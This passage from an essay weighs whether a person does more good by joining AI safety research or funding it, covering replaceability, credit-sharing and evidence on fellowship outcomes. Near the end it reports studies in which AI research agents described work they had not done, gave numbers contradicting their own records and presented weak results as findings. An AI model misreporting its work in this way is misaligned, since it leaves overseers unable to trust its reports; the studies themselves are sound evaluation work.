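In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) offer a different reason why the risk might fall. As societies grow richer, they become willing to give up more for safety, so in theory the risk could rise for a time and then decline if governments choose good policies.

### Doing research or paying for it

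Most of these estimates compare safety research with donations to global health, where the evidence is best. If saving a life costs $5,000, removing one microdoom would be worth as much as donating $40 million. In the middle version of the estimate in years of life, a researcher does as much good as someone who gives £62.5 million a year. In the low version, the researcher does slightly less good than someone who gives £3,000 a year. Either the researcher or the donor could therefore do more good, depending on inputs that nobody can check.

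It is also the wrong comparison for a donor who already accepts the case for safety research, since she could fund that instead. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to employ one more researcher. A donor who gives that much each year adds one researcher to the field, just as she would by joining it herself. A donor who gives $20,000 adds a tenth of a researcher, so she would do about ten times as much by becoming one, provided she is as good as the person her money would have helped hire. The risk of catastrophe, the number of lives at stake and the effect of each doubling don't change this result, because they affect both options equally.

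As with METR, how much a donation or another applicant adds depends on whether organisations are short of money or people. If they are turning away good candidates for lack of funds, a donation can add a researcher, while one more applicant may add only the difference between her work and that of the person she displaces.

Ability also matters. In the skewed model, the top tenth of researchers remove about 2,600 microdooms each and the median researcher removes 31. A donor would have to fund more than 80 median researchers to match one in the top tenth, which at $200,000 each would cost over $16 million a year. But a newcomer can't easily tell whether she would be in the top tenth. If she would be a median researcher and earns enough elsewhere to fund two others like her, by this model she would remove twice as much risk by donating.

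## Would someone else have done the work anyway?

The student who compared a safety career with donations counted only 30% of the career's effect, because somebody else might have done the rest. Nobody can know such a figure exactly, but we can work out what it depends on.

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. If she turns the job down, the charity will hire someone else, who might save nine, so her taking the job saves one extra life a week. If she instead takes a well-paid job and donates most of her salary, she replaces somebody there too, but that person would probably have donated very little. MacAskill concludes that people like Sophie can usually do more good by donating.

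The argument has two parts: whether anyone else would have filled the post, and how good that person would have been.

difference made = her work − (chance that someone else fills the post × what that person would do)

In MacAskill's example this is 10 − (1 × 9) = 1. If there is only a 60% chance that the charity can find another doctor, Sophie saves 10 − (0.6 × 9) = 4.6 lives a week. If that doctor would also save only five lives a week, she saves 10 − (0.6 × 5) = 7.

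80,000 Hours promoted the argument in its early years. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for sometimes oversimplifying the argument by implying that the work people do directly in a job usually makes almost no difference. It worried that this had put people off working for effective charities, including 80,000 Hours itself. The argument shows only that a person's impact is smaller than it looks, and that smaller impact can still be large.

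People had also used replaceability to excuse harmful jobs. MacAskill argues that an engineer at a petrochemical company makes nobody worse off by taking the job if her replacement would have caused just as much pollution. 80,000 Hours replied that it can be wrong to harm someone even if the harm would happen anyway, which is similar to Budolfson's argument about the group assault.

### Would anyone have filled the post?

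According to 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, when one more person looks for a certain kind of work, the number of people doing it usually rises by between zero and one. The extra worker lowers wages very slightly, so employers hire a little more and some other workers leave for different jobs. On average, the newcomer adds half a job if employers and workers respond equally strongly, and three quarters of a job if employers respond three times as strongly as workers.

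Its guess for charities is between a half and one, because people who badly want to work for a charity won't leave over a small fall in pay. A newcomer adds almost nothing where the number of places is fixed, as it roughly is for trainee barristers in Britain. She adds nearly a whole job where an employer will hire anyone who meets a very high standard and can't find enough such people, as in the paper's example of GiveWell. These figures come mostly from theory, since economists have rarely measured such responses in a single occupation.

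### Would the replacement have been as good?

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) used simulated applicants to show that whether a larger pool makes the person hired easier to replace depends on how ability varies among applicants.

If ability varies like height, nobody is far ahead of everyone else. As more people apply, the gap between the best two shrinks and levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability varies like income, a few people are far better than the rest. A larger pool is more likely to include one of them, and the gap between the best two grows, so having more applicants can make the winner harder to replace.

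This applies to an employer filling one post. In the simulation where ability varied like income, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. If a fellowship admits thirty people, the last person admitted probably has almost the same ability as the first person rejected.

80,000 Hours was unsure which pattern fits real jobs. It cited some evidence that doctors' output varies like height, and suspected that output in academic research is more unequal. It also found that the gap shrinks when employers misjudge applicants.

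Asking employers is little help. In one survey of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good, the answers implied that the second choice for a post was worth about a third less than the first. A sceptic pointed out that, taken literally, this means an employer would be as happy with its first choice working 68% of full-time hours as with its second choice working full time, for the same salary. Employers also never see how the person they rejected would have done in the job.

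### Where does the displaced candidate go?

Sophie's example covers only the person she replaces, but that person may take another job and displace someone there. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the Iteration Effect and argued that the whole chain of replacements matters. Suppose three safety organisations have one post each, and the numbers show how much useful work each person would do in that post.

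| Organisation | Without the newcomer | With the newcomer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana, 9 | Newcomer, 10 | +1 |
| B | Ben, 6 | Ana, 8 | +2 |
| C | Cleo, 4 | Ben, 5 | +1 |

The newcomer is only slightly better than Ana, but her arrival adds 4 units in total, because Ana and Ben each move to a job where they do more than the person they replace. Cleo leaves the field. If organisation C could not have filled the job without Ben, his arrival there would add 5 units instead of 1, and the total would be 8.

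*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes a chain like this among software developers at charities. A commenter suggested that people can also make a difference by freeing others' time. A lawyer, for example, might save other people four years of paperwork every year. The reply was that this counts only if the next candidate wouldn't have saved them as much time.

People displaced by a hire may also leave the field. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who takes a post that an equally suitable person would have filled may mostly be helping with whatever the displaced people do next. If Ana is displaced and takes a job in public health because she cares more about pandemics than about AI, the newcomer has added one unit of work to AI safety and perhaps eight to pandemic prevention. This matters most in organisations that work on several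 causes.

### Why individual impacts don't add up

Victoria hears about effective giving from Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. She then gives $1 million to charities recommended by Animal Charity Evaluators. Suppose the charities would have received none of this money if Victoria or either organization had not been involved. Each of the three then has a counterfactual impact of $1 million. Adding these up gives $3 million, though the charities received only $1 million.

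The figures are consistent because each compares what happened with a different alternative. Victoria's figure uses a world in which she did nothing and the two organisations carried on. To find what the three achieved together, we have to imagine a world in which none of them acted, and the difference is then $1 million. Similarly, someone who pulls a drowning child from a pond, calls an ambulance and gives first aid may have needed to do all three to save the child, but has still saved only one child.

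The sum of individual impacts can also be too small. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently in the seventeenth century. If either had not done so, the world would still have had it from the other, so by this measure neither made much difference.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the credit so that the shares always add up to the total. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, credits each with whatever changes when it joins, and averages this over every possible order. Victoria and the two organisations can join in six orders. In each, the first two to join change nothing and the last brings in the whole gift. Each party comes last in two of the six:

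2/6 × $1,000,000 = $333,333

When the parties aren't all necessary, they get different Shapley shares. Suppose a job is worth 100 and two equally good people apply. The work can't happen without the employer, so the employer's counterfactual impact is 100. Either applicant could replace the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley calculation instead averages what each party adds over the six orders in which the three could join. The employer adds 100 whenever it isn't first, which happens in four of the six orders, so it gets 66.7. Each applicant gets 16.7. With seven applicants, the employer gets 87.5 and each applicant about 1.8.

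### Which measure should guide a decision?

Defenders of the Shapley value argue that people who each maximise their counterfactual impact can achieve less in total. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They could pay for a joint project worth 15, or each could pay for a separate project worth 10. Each can claim the full 15 for the joint project, because it needs them both, so each prefers it to a project worth 10. But the separate projects would have produced 20 in total. The Shapley value credits each of them with only 7.5 for the joint project, so if they maximised that instead, they would choose the separate ones.

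Defenders of counterfactual impact reply that Alice has miscounted. If her offer to share the cost draws Bob away from his own project, she must subtract the 10 he would have produced there. Her offer then adds only 5, so she would do better alone. Critics accept this in principle but say that charities rarely subtract such losses from their reported results.

Choosing the option with the highest Shapley value can also lead to a worse outcome. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project and can't get it back. Alice's money produces 15 if she joins him, but only 10 if she goes her own way, and then his is wasted. Her Shapley share of the joint project is still 7.5, so she would go her own way if she followed the measure. Parfit's objection to equal shares applies too. When five people go on a rescue that needs only four, each person's Shapley value is a fifth of the lives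 saved, although the fifth person saved nobody by going.

Another problem is deciding who counts as one party. Imagine that an Indian state pays for vaccinations, and a small charity's reminders lead another 500,000 people to get them. If the government counts as one party, the charity's share is 250,000. If ten government agencies were all necessary and each counts separately, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, even though everyone did the same work.

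Someone choosing between jobs therefore needs to consider the counterfactual, including how other people will react to her choice. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a prize, or for checking whether three organisations are all reporting the same million dollars to their donors.

### Would someone else have made the discovery?

A researcher may be the only person working on her problem and still be replaceable, if somebody else would have solved it a little later. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They concluded that such advances become almost inevitable once the necessary earlier work exists. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, and that many apparent exceptions occur because others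 gave up after someone else published first.

Merton still thought that individuals mattered. He and Elinor Barber found that the physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently, and that it took 30 other scientists to match them. Somebody else could have made any one of these discoveries, but it's unlikely that a single other person would have made them all.

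In *Leading The Parade*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth compares many famous scientists, including Newton and Leibniz, to the person at the front of a parade, who could turn down a side street without changing the parade's route. He thinks Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending information, probably did change the route. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid the foundations about 20 years earlier, and nobody else had made much progress since. Wentworth thinks anyone else would probably have taken decades to work out the main ideas.

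He measures a discoverer's impact by how many years later the discovery would have come without them. Ten years might be close to the most anyone has achieved, but he knows of no systematic study. He applies the same reasoning to politics. Many countries abolished slavery at around the same time, mostly through separate campaigns, so he suspects that particular campaigners made less difference than it seems.

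Wentworth also argues that if two people discovered calculus at about the same time, it would be surprising if nobody else was close, but this doesn't follow. Suppose that the number of people in a generation able to make each possible discovery varies by chance, with an average of one. Then 37% of discoveries will be made by nobody, 37% by one person, 18% by two people, and 8% by three or more. So about 70% of the discoveries made by more than one person will have exactly two discoverers, and would have come later if those two had done something else. Merton's records look similar, with two discoverers in 179 of 264 cases, but they don't settle the matter because they may leave out people who were close and stopped when they heard the news. Newton still made little difference by himself, because Leibniz also discovered calculus.

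A discovery with only one discoverer is hard to interpret for the same reason. Shannon may have had rivals who never published. Gregor Mendel had no rivals when he worked out the laws of heredity in the 1860s, but scientists ignored his results until others rediscovered them around 1900, so he may not have made genetics develop much sooner.

The value of finding an AI safety method a few years early depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose a researcher finds a method three years before anyone else would have. If dangerous AI arrives during those three years, developers have the method only because of her. If it arrives later, they would have had it anyway, though other research may have benefited from the early start. If dangerous AI has a 5% chance of arriving in each of those years, there is about a 15% chance that developers have the method in time only because of her. By the same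 reasoning, the three months that the volunteer gained with her test would have about a 1% chance of mattering in this way.

### Who is hard to replace in 2026?

According to a late April 2026 review of hiring in AI safety, the field has too many beginners and too few experienced people. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, by the review's estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete them in 2026, about twice McAleese's count of everyone working in the field in 2025. Some people do several fellowships in a row, so the number of newcomers is probably smaller.

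The 3% is less discouraging than it looks, because people can apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten would have a 26% chance of getting into at least one. In practice the chances aren't independent, since a weak application is likely to fail everywhere.

A low acceptance rate may also mean that successful applicants are easy to replace, depending on why the programme rejected the others. If a fellowship has 30 places and 100 suitable applicants, one more suitable applicant doesn't increase the number of fellows. However, the review found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. If this is because too few applicants are good enough, one more good applicant fills a place that would have stayed empty. If it is because there are too few mentors, she takes a place from someone else.

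Mentors seem to be scarce. Experienced researchers have little time to supervise beginners, so organisations look for people who can already work independently. Suppose a new mentor can supervise four fellows whom a programme would otherwise have turned away. The programme then trains four more people, whereas one more strong applicant may not increase the number trained at all. A mentor doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, because managing research requires different skills.

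There is a similar shortage of senior operations staff. An organisation without a capable head of operations may be unable to hire more researchers even if it has the money. According to an April 2026 post announcing a training programme for managers, organisers and other generalists, research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often get hundreds of applications but only zero to five qualified applicants. The programme's organisers counted about seven fellowships for people outside research, with around 300 places a year. They were promoting their own programme, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage.

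Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide which AI safety projects to fund, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 people distribute $300 million, each handles nearly $7 million on average. Funders say they miss promising projects for lack of staff time. Another grantmaker wouldn't add $7 million worth of good work, since the best projects may already have funding, but she could find some good projects that would otherwise go unfunded.

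A shortage of grantmakers or operations staff makes only the people suited to those jobs hard to replace. If hundreds apply and three are suitable, the rest are as replaceable as before. Few people have both the experience and the good knowledge of AI safety that many of these jobs require. Someone who has spent 15 years running a hospital department may have the experience but need months to learn enough about AI safety. One hiring manager in the field said it was possible to teach a technical person to manage people, but not to teach a manager without a technical background enough to set research priorities.

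The review is limited because its author had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot. There was almost no public information about what policy organisations need, and no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. An applicant can get better evidence about her own case by asking the employer what it would do if she turned down the job, as 80,000 Hours suggested in 2015. The employer's wish to persuade her to accept may bias its answer.

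### Do a few people do most of the good?

If a small minority of people produce most of the value, they are hard to replace and almost everyone else is easy to replace. In the skewed model, for example, a tenth of the field achieves 90% of the results. Supporters of this view often point to differences between projects, which may not reflect differences between people. MacAskill cites an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good for the same money as the median programme, but the people who run the best programmes may be no more able than the people who run the others.

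*Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, an essay from 2024, argues that nobody achieves anything alone. A researcher depends on teachers, colleagues and people who put her results into practice. If all of them get their share of the credit, the essay argues, nobody will have hundreds of times more credit than everybody else. It adds that belief in a few extraordinary people can discourage voting, protest and other things that work only when many people do them, and lead people to treat those with more influence as worth more. Shortly after publishing the essay, its author became less confident of some of its conclusions.

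Sharing credit reduces the differences less than the essay implies. Suppose a founder has ten employees, each of whom produces 10 units of work if she is there and none otherwise. Removing the founder would lose 100 units, while removing one employee would lose 10. If credit is shared using the Shapley value, the founder gets 50 units and each employee gets 5, so the founder still gets ten times as much. But if someone else would have started the same organisation a month later, the founder made little difference, regardless of how much credit she gets.

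Counting papers or citations can't settle the dispute, because we still wouldn't know what would have happened without the researchers who wrote the papers. 80,000 Hours also thinks citation counts probably exaggerate differences in productivity. If Wentworth is right about the history of science, many of the people with the most impressive records were only slightly ahead of someone else.

Luck can also produce very unequal results among people of equal ability. Suppose 100 equally good researchers each try a different approach to the same problem, and exactly one approach will work. One person will end up producing all the value, but each had a 1% chance of being that person at the start. If safety research works like this, a newcomer shouldn't give up just because she doesn't look like a future star.

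## What happened to the people who joined?

Nobody has followed a representative group of people who set out to work on AI safety. The best evidence about their careers comes from fellowships, which have an incentive to report good results, and from a few people who looked up former fellows online. Several of these sources found that about 80% of former fellows were working in the field, but none of them compared the fellows with similar people who didn't take part.

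### Where the fellows went

MATS is a twelve-week research fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. When it surveyed its alumni in 2024, 72 people replied, and 78% of them were working on AI alignment. The response rate was 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in all. The share of all alumni working on alignment was therefore between 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were, and 90%, if all of them were. It was probably below 78%, since people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

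MATS received 123 replies to a second survey in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106, but gave no response rate. Its table lists between 83% and 100% of each cohort at an AI safety organisation, while its written summary gives 50 to 80% or more. The table also lists at least half of every cohort at a leading AI company, so many people must be counted in both categories, unless the data contain an error. MATS warns that successful alumni are more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper bound.

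In its recruiting material, MATS says that 80% of the people who graduated before 2025 now work on AI safety or security (*Apply to MATS 9.0*). That figure leaves out recent graduates, who may still be looking for a job. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives about 80% for alumni in general.

Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. He also found about 80% working in AI safety, though he didn't formally define that and presents the result as a rough indication. A third of his profiles were from MATS, so it isn't surprising that the two figures agree. He could only include people who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field may be less likely to mention one. He estimated that about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

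Clay also found that 11% of fellows later did another fellowship. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge. He thinks repeat fellowships look inefficient, but one reader suggested that some people need six months of support to change careers instead of three.

### Organisations that alumni founded

According to MATS, about 10% of its alumni from before 2025 co-founded a safety or security start-up that is still active. One is Apollo Research, whose head, Marius Hobbhahn, says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Another is Timaeus. Jesse Hoogland thinks something like its research programme would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year.

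*Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* also lists two founders of Apollo among the alumni of AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme that started in 2018. Hobbhahn attended both programmes and says that MATS did more for him. Both programmes may have been necessary, like the two organisations behind Victoria's donation, but adding up their achievements would count Apollo twice.

Programmes also disagree about what counts as a good outcome. MATS lists OpenAI among the places where its alumni work on safety, while AI Safety Camp considers jobs there harmful on balance.

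### What a new researcher costs

AI Safety Camp puts participants into small teams, each working on a research project. It commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess the results. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the camp published Arb's preliminary estimate that the programme produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 it spent. The organisers put the cost per participant at $600 to $3,000. If the low figure in each range corresponds to the low figure in the other, and the high to the high, between one in 20 and one in 10 participants became AI safety researchers.

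Arb acknowledged that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, who might have become researchers without it. If half of them would have, the cost of each additional researcher doubles to between $24,000 and $60,000.

A critic of the camp objected that counting researchers doesn't measure the quality of their research, and could find only two recent papers among those the camp listed. The organisers replied that most of the value comes from what participants do later. The critic also pointed out that the camp had commissioned the assessment, so it wasn't independent. The camp lists two of Arb's founders among its alumni, although Arb gave the main work to someone with no connection to the camp.

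One organiser guessed that MATS costs about $50,000 per person. Even if none of its fellows would have entered the field otherwise, that is more per new researcher than Arb estimated for the camp. But MATS tries to select the most promising people and gives them far more help, so it could still achieve more per dollar.

### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety examined what 17 training programmes, including MATS, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's fellowship, had published about their results. The specialist used AI to search for the evidence, then checked every figure against the programmes' own pages.

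| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats next to its main figure | 2 |

Funders have put at least $70 million into such programmes, and the auditor often found the least detail from the best-funded ones. BlueDot Impact, which had raised $35 million, reported that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or say how many graduates it had counted. LASR Labs gave its figure of 90% working in AI safety or security only in recruitment posts, and the Talos Fellowship gave its figure, 58 of 83 alumni, only in an appeal for donations. Only AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000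 a year, commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

The auditor acknowledged that most of these programmes are small and busy, and that their staff have no training in evaluation. One programme outside the 17, ML4Good, responded by publishing its own assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome. That assessment had no comparison group either, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

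The missing comparison group is the most serious problem, because a programme that chooses very promising people will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows later work in AI safety. If 75 of them would have done so anyway, the programme added five people to the field, but if only 20 would have, it added 60. An alumni survey would show 80% in both cases.

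In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. The auditor argued that people this determined are the most likely to have found another way into the field. MATS may therefore be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the effect of its training.

People answering a survey may not know what would have happened otherwise. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This result is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and someone who answered "possibly" may think it very unlikely that MATS made the difference.

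Even if a fellow would not have found a safety job on their own, the employer might have hired someone just as good. A programme could learn more by asking employers who else they had considered. The auditor found only one organisation that came close to doing this. 80,000 Hours reported 15 cases in which it recommended someone the employer had not otherwise been considering, and the employer hired them.

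Alumni's own explanations leave both possibilities open. In the 2025 survey, 32 people said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, and 24 said it had given them professional connections. Better skills add to the work the field can do, whereas a stronger CV may only help someone beat an equally good applicant. It may also save the employer time in choosing.

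### How MATS replied

A MATS staff member replied to the audit that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety quickly, not just those who would never have got there otherwise. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Speed matters if dangerous AI may arrive within a few years. But the auditor pointed out that researchers could measure speed too, by comparing how long fellows and rejected applicants take to find their first job in the field.

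The staff member also said that Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. Its evaluators might understand AI safety better than an outside analyst would. Other readers answered that nobody else can check a private assessment, and that choosing the best available grant is a different task from measuring a programme's effect. Applicants and other donors can't learn from a private assessment either. The staff member agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better, and would have liked to fund one but saw a conflict of interest.

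Another difficulty is deciding what to measure, because MATS ultimately aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly. People in the field also disagree about whether some well-known research has helped. A reader replied that any funder who assesses a programme must have some standard of success, however complicated, and could state it in advance.

One reader with a background in global health suggested that MATS admit some people at random from its best applicants and compare them with those who missed out. MATS objected that its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, that worse choices would waste the mentors' time, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The auditor had proposed using admissions decisions that programmes have already made, which avoids the first two problems.

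### Comparing people on either side of the line

If a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70, applicants who scored 69 and 71 are probably almost equally able, but only one of them got in. The auditor's proposal, which statisticians call a *regression discontinuity design*, uses that accident:

1. Choose the measure of success, such as full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the decision, and publish the choice before looking at any results.
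2. Collect the scores of past applicants, with their consent or another legal basis for using them.
3. Look up what each person is doing now, on LinkedIn or in lists of publications. Ideally, whoever does this doesn't know who got in.
4. See how success changes with the score on each side of the line, and measure the jump at the line itself.

Here are some invented results for a programme that admits people who score 70 or more:

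| Score | Admitted? | Working in AI safety after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | No | 30% |
| 65–69 | No | 35% |
| 70–74 | Yes | 55% |
| 75–79 | Yes | 60% |

If the groups are the same size, 57.5% of admitted applicants and 32.5% of rejected ones work in AI safety, a difference of 25 percentage points. But applicants with higher scores are more likely to work in AI safety whether or not they get in, by 5 points per row. Extending both trends to the admission cutoff gives about 37.5% for people who just missed it and 52.5% for people who just got in, so the estimated effect of the programme is 15 points.

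This is the effect of getting into one programme compared with whatever rejected applicants do instead. If many of them join a similar fellowship, the jump will be small even if both fellowships are useful.

The main obstacle is that too few applicants fall near the line. The auditor gave cohort sizes of 60 for MATS, 30 for ARENA and 12 to 16 for LASR Labs. Suppose a study compares 20 people just above the line with 20 just below it, and the true success rates are 55% and 40%. Chance alone could then move the measured difference about 30 points in either direction, so a useful programme might well appear to do nothing or even harm people. Reliably detecting a 15-point effect takes about 170 people on each side, and more if the study also has to estimate the trends. The auditor therefore recommended pooling data from several programmes, although this makes it harder to tell which of them work.

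Some programmes also have no single cutoff for admission. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and used language models to help score them. About 600 reached the final stage, where mentors ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers. Applicants who just reached the final stage gained only a chance of a place. If one in ten of them got in, and the fellowship raised their chance of working in AI safety by 15 percentage points, they would be only 1.5 points more likely to work in the field than applicants who just missed the final stage. Comparing the last person each mentor chose with the first person that mentor turned down would work better, although another mentor might take the person who was turned down.

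Even a large study would measure only the effect on people near the admissions cutoff. Someone who had worked with ML4Good said that a course for fifteen people is mostly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other twelve combined. The auditor replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Results for people near the cutoff can help a funder decide whether a programme should admit 70 people instead of 60, but they don't settle whether it should exist.

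### Near misses in science

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, used such a comparison to study scientists in the Netherlands who had applied for an early-career grant. Over the next eight years, those just above the funding cutoff won more than twice as much research funding as those just below it, partly because those who missed out applied less often for later grants.

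Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang found a different pattern in *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019). They compared young scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health. A near miss made people more likely to disappear from the agency's funding system for good, but those who stayed later wrote more highly cited papers than the narrow winners. Weaker scientists may have been more likely to leave, but the researchers concluded that this didn't explain the whole difference.

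Both studies suggest that being turned down can end a promising career partly because the person stops trying. They concern grants to scientists who were already trained, so neither shows how much a few months of training would help a newcomer to AI safety.

### Can anyone tell who will do well?

*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* describes one senior AI safety researcher's rough check of their own first impressions. The researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety, then rated on a ten-point scale how promising each had seemed at the time and how promising each seemed now. The average rating rose by only 0.05 points, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large because most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now seemed most promising had at first seemed "somewhat above average"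 and "below average".

If the changes followed a bell curve and didn't depend on the first rating, someone rated two points below another person would overtake them about 15% of the time. With a gap of a tenth of a point, this would happen about 48% of the time. But people with low first ratings tended to rise and those with high ones to fall, so overtaking was probably more common. This fits the auditor's view that scores can separate strong applicants from weak ones but are little help in telling who is better near the cutoff.

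The evidence is limited because the researcher reconstructed the first ratings years later, already knowing how people had turned out. The researcher also judged people from a meeting, whereas some programmes set tests and hold several interviews.

### Deciding whether to apply

If a fellowship reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety, that doesn't mean a new fellow would have an 80% chance of doing so, or that the fellowship would be the reason. An applicant can ask the programme how many alumni it traced and what happened to the people it nearly accepted. She has better information than any survey provides about what she would do instead. A fellowship may delay her if she already has an offer of similar work, but it could change much more if she would otherwise stay in an unrelated job.

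She doesn't need to settle the question before applying, because applying takes far less time than the fellowship. MATS also offers fellows a $15,000 stipend, housing and meals, so money may be less of an obstacle than it is for someone studying alone for a year.

How much a rejection should discourage an applicant depends on how many people the programme turns away. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 30 places, and 100 of them could become good researchers. Even if the programme chooses perfectly, 70 of the 970 people it rejects could also become good researchers. A rejection therefore lowers an applicant's chance of having that potential only from 10% to about 7%.

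Rejection from a programme that is easier to get into is a worse sign about an applicant's potential. One early course on AI alignment made offers to 342 of its 450 applicants, or 76%. If a programme accepts 760 of 1,000 applicants, including 95 of the 100 with the most potential, only 5 of the 240 it rejects have that potential, or about 2%.

*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* gives several examples of people who did well after discouraging starts. Beth Barnes twice came close to losing a job, and when her temporary research post at an AI lab ended, the lab offered her only a junior operations job. She later led the evaluations project that became METR. These stories show that early judgements can be wrong, but not how often, because they come only from people who succeeded.

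An applicant learns more from several rejections than from one, but if every programme read the same thin CV, they may all have missed the same strengths. Reviewers for one doctoral programme in AI at Berkeley were expected to spend only about ten minutes on each application in the first round. She could learn more by finishing a small research project and asking someone in the field to criticise it.

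## Does human effort still count when AI does much of the research?

Someone training for safety research has to guess how much of it people will still be doing when she is ready. Suppose a project takes ten weeks: one to choose the question and decide how to measure success, eight to write code and run experiments, and one to check the results. If AI takes over the middle eight weeks, a newcomer who can only write code and run experiments has nothing left to contribute. But someone who can choose questions and check results now spends two weeks on each project instead of ten, so she can finish five in the time one used to take. Automation makes her work more valuable, at least until AI can do it too.

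### Where automated researchers beat people

The strongest evidence that AI can replace safety researchers comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The team built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to fix ten common faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. Five automated researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one searched the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, checked the model's scores on several public tests, and tried again.

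For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in Claude fees, so five cost about $130 for that time, plus computing. The people were paid $150 an hour, or $1,200 each for a full eight hours.

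Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck inflated its score. If 150 equally good methods are each scored with a typical random error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high. The people had only 30 ideas across all seven faults, so luck helped them less. Researchers at leading companies might also have had better ideas.

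Another result is more worrying for people who hope to contribute ideas. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the AI chose its own direction, and found that the human ideas made no difference. A person's suggestion for what to try may therefore add little when a test can score the result. But people had chosen the faults and the tests, and an automated researcher has no score to improve when a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have written a test for it.

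### Where they still fail

AI does much worse when nobody has defined success in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the unpublished papers' authors graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

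The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same problems during the work and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither agent spent even half its budget. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. However, two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way.

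A larger test with newer models had a similar result. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished ideas that would extend their own work, along with the conditions a good paper must meet. Each of nine AI agents then wrote a paper on every idea. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

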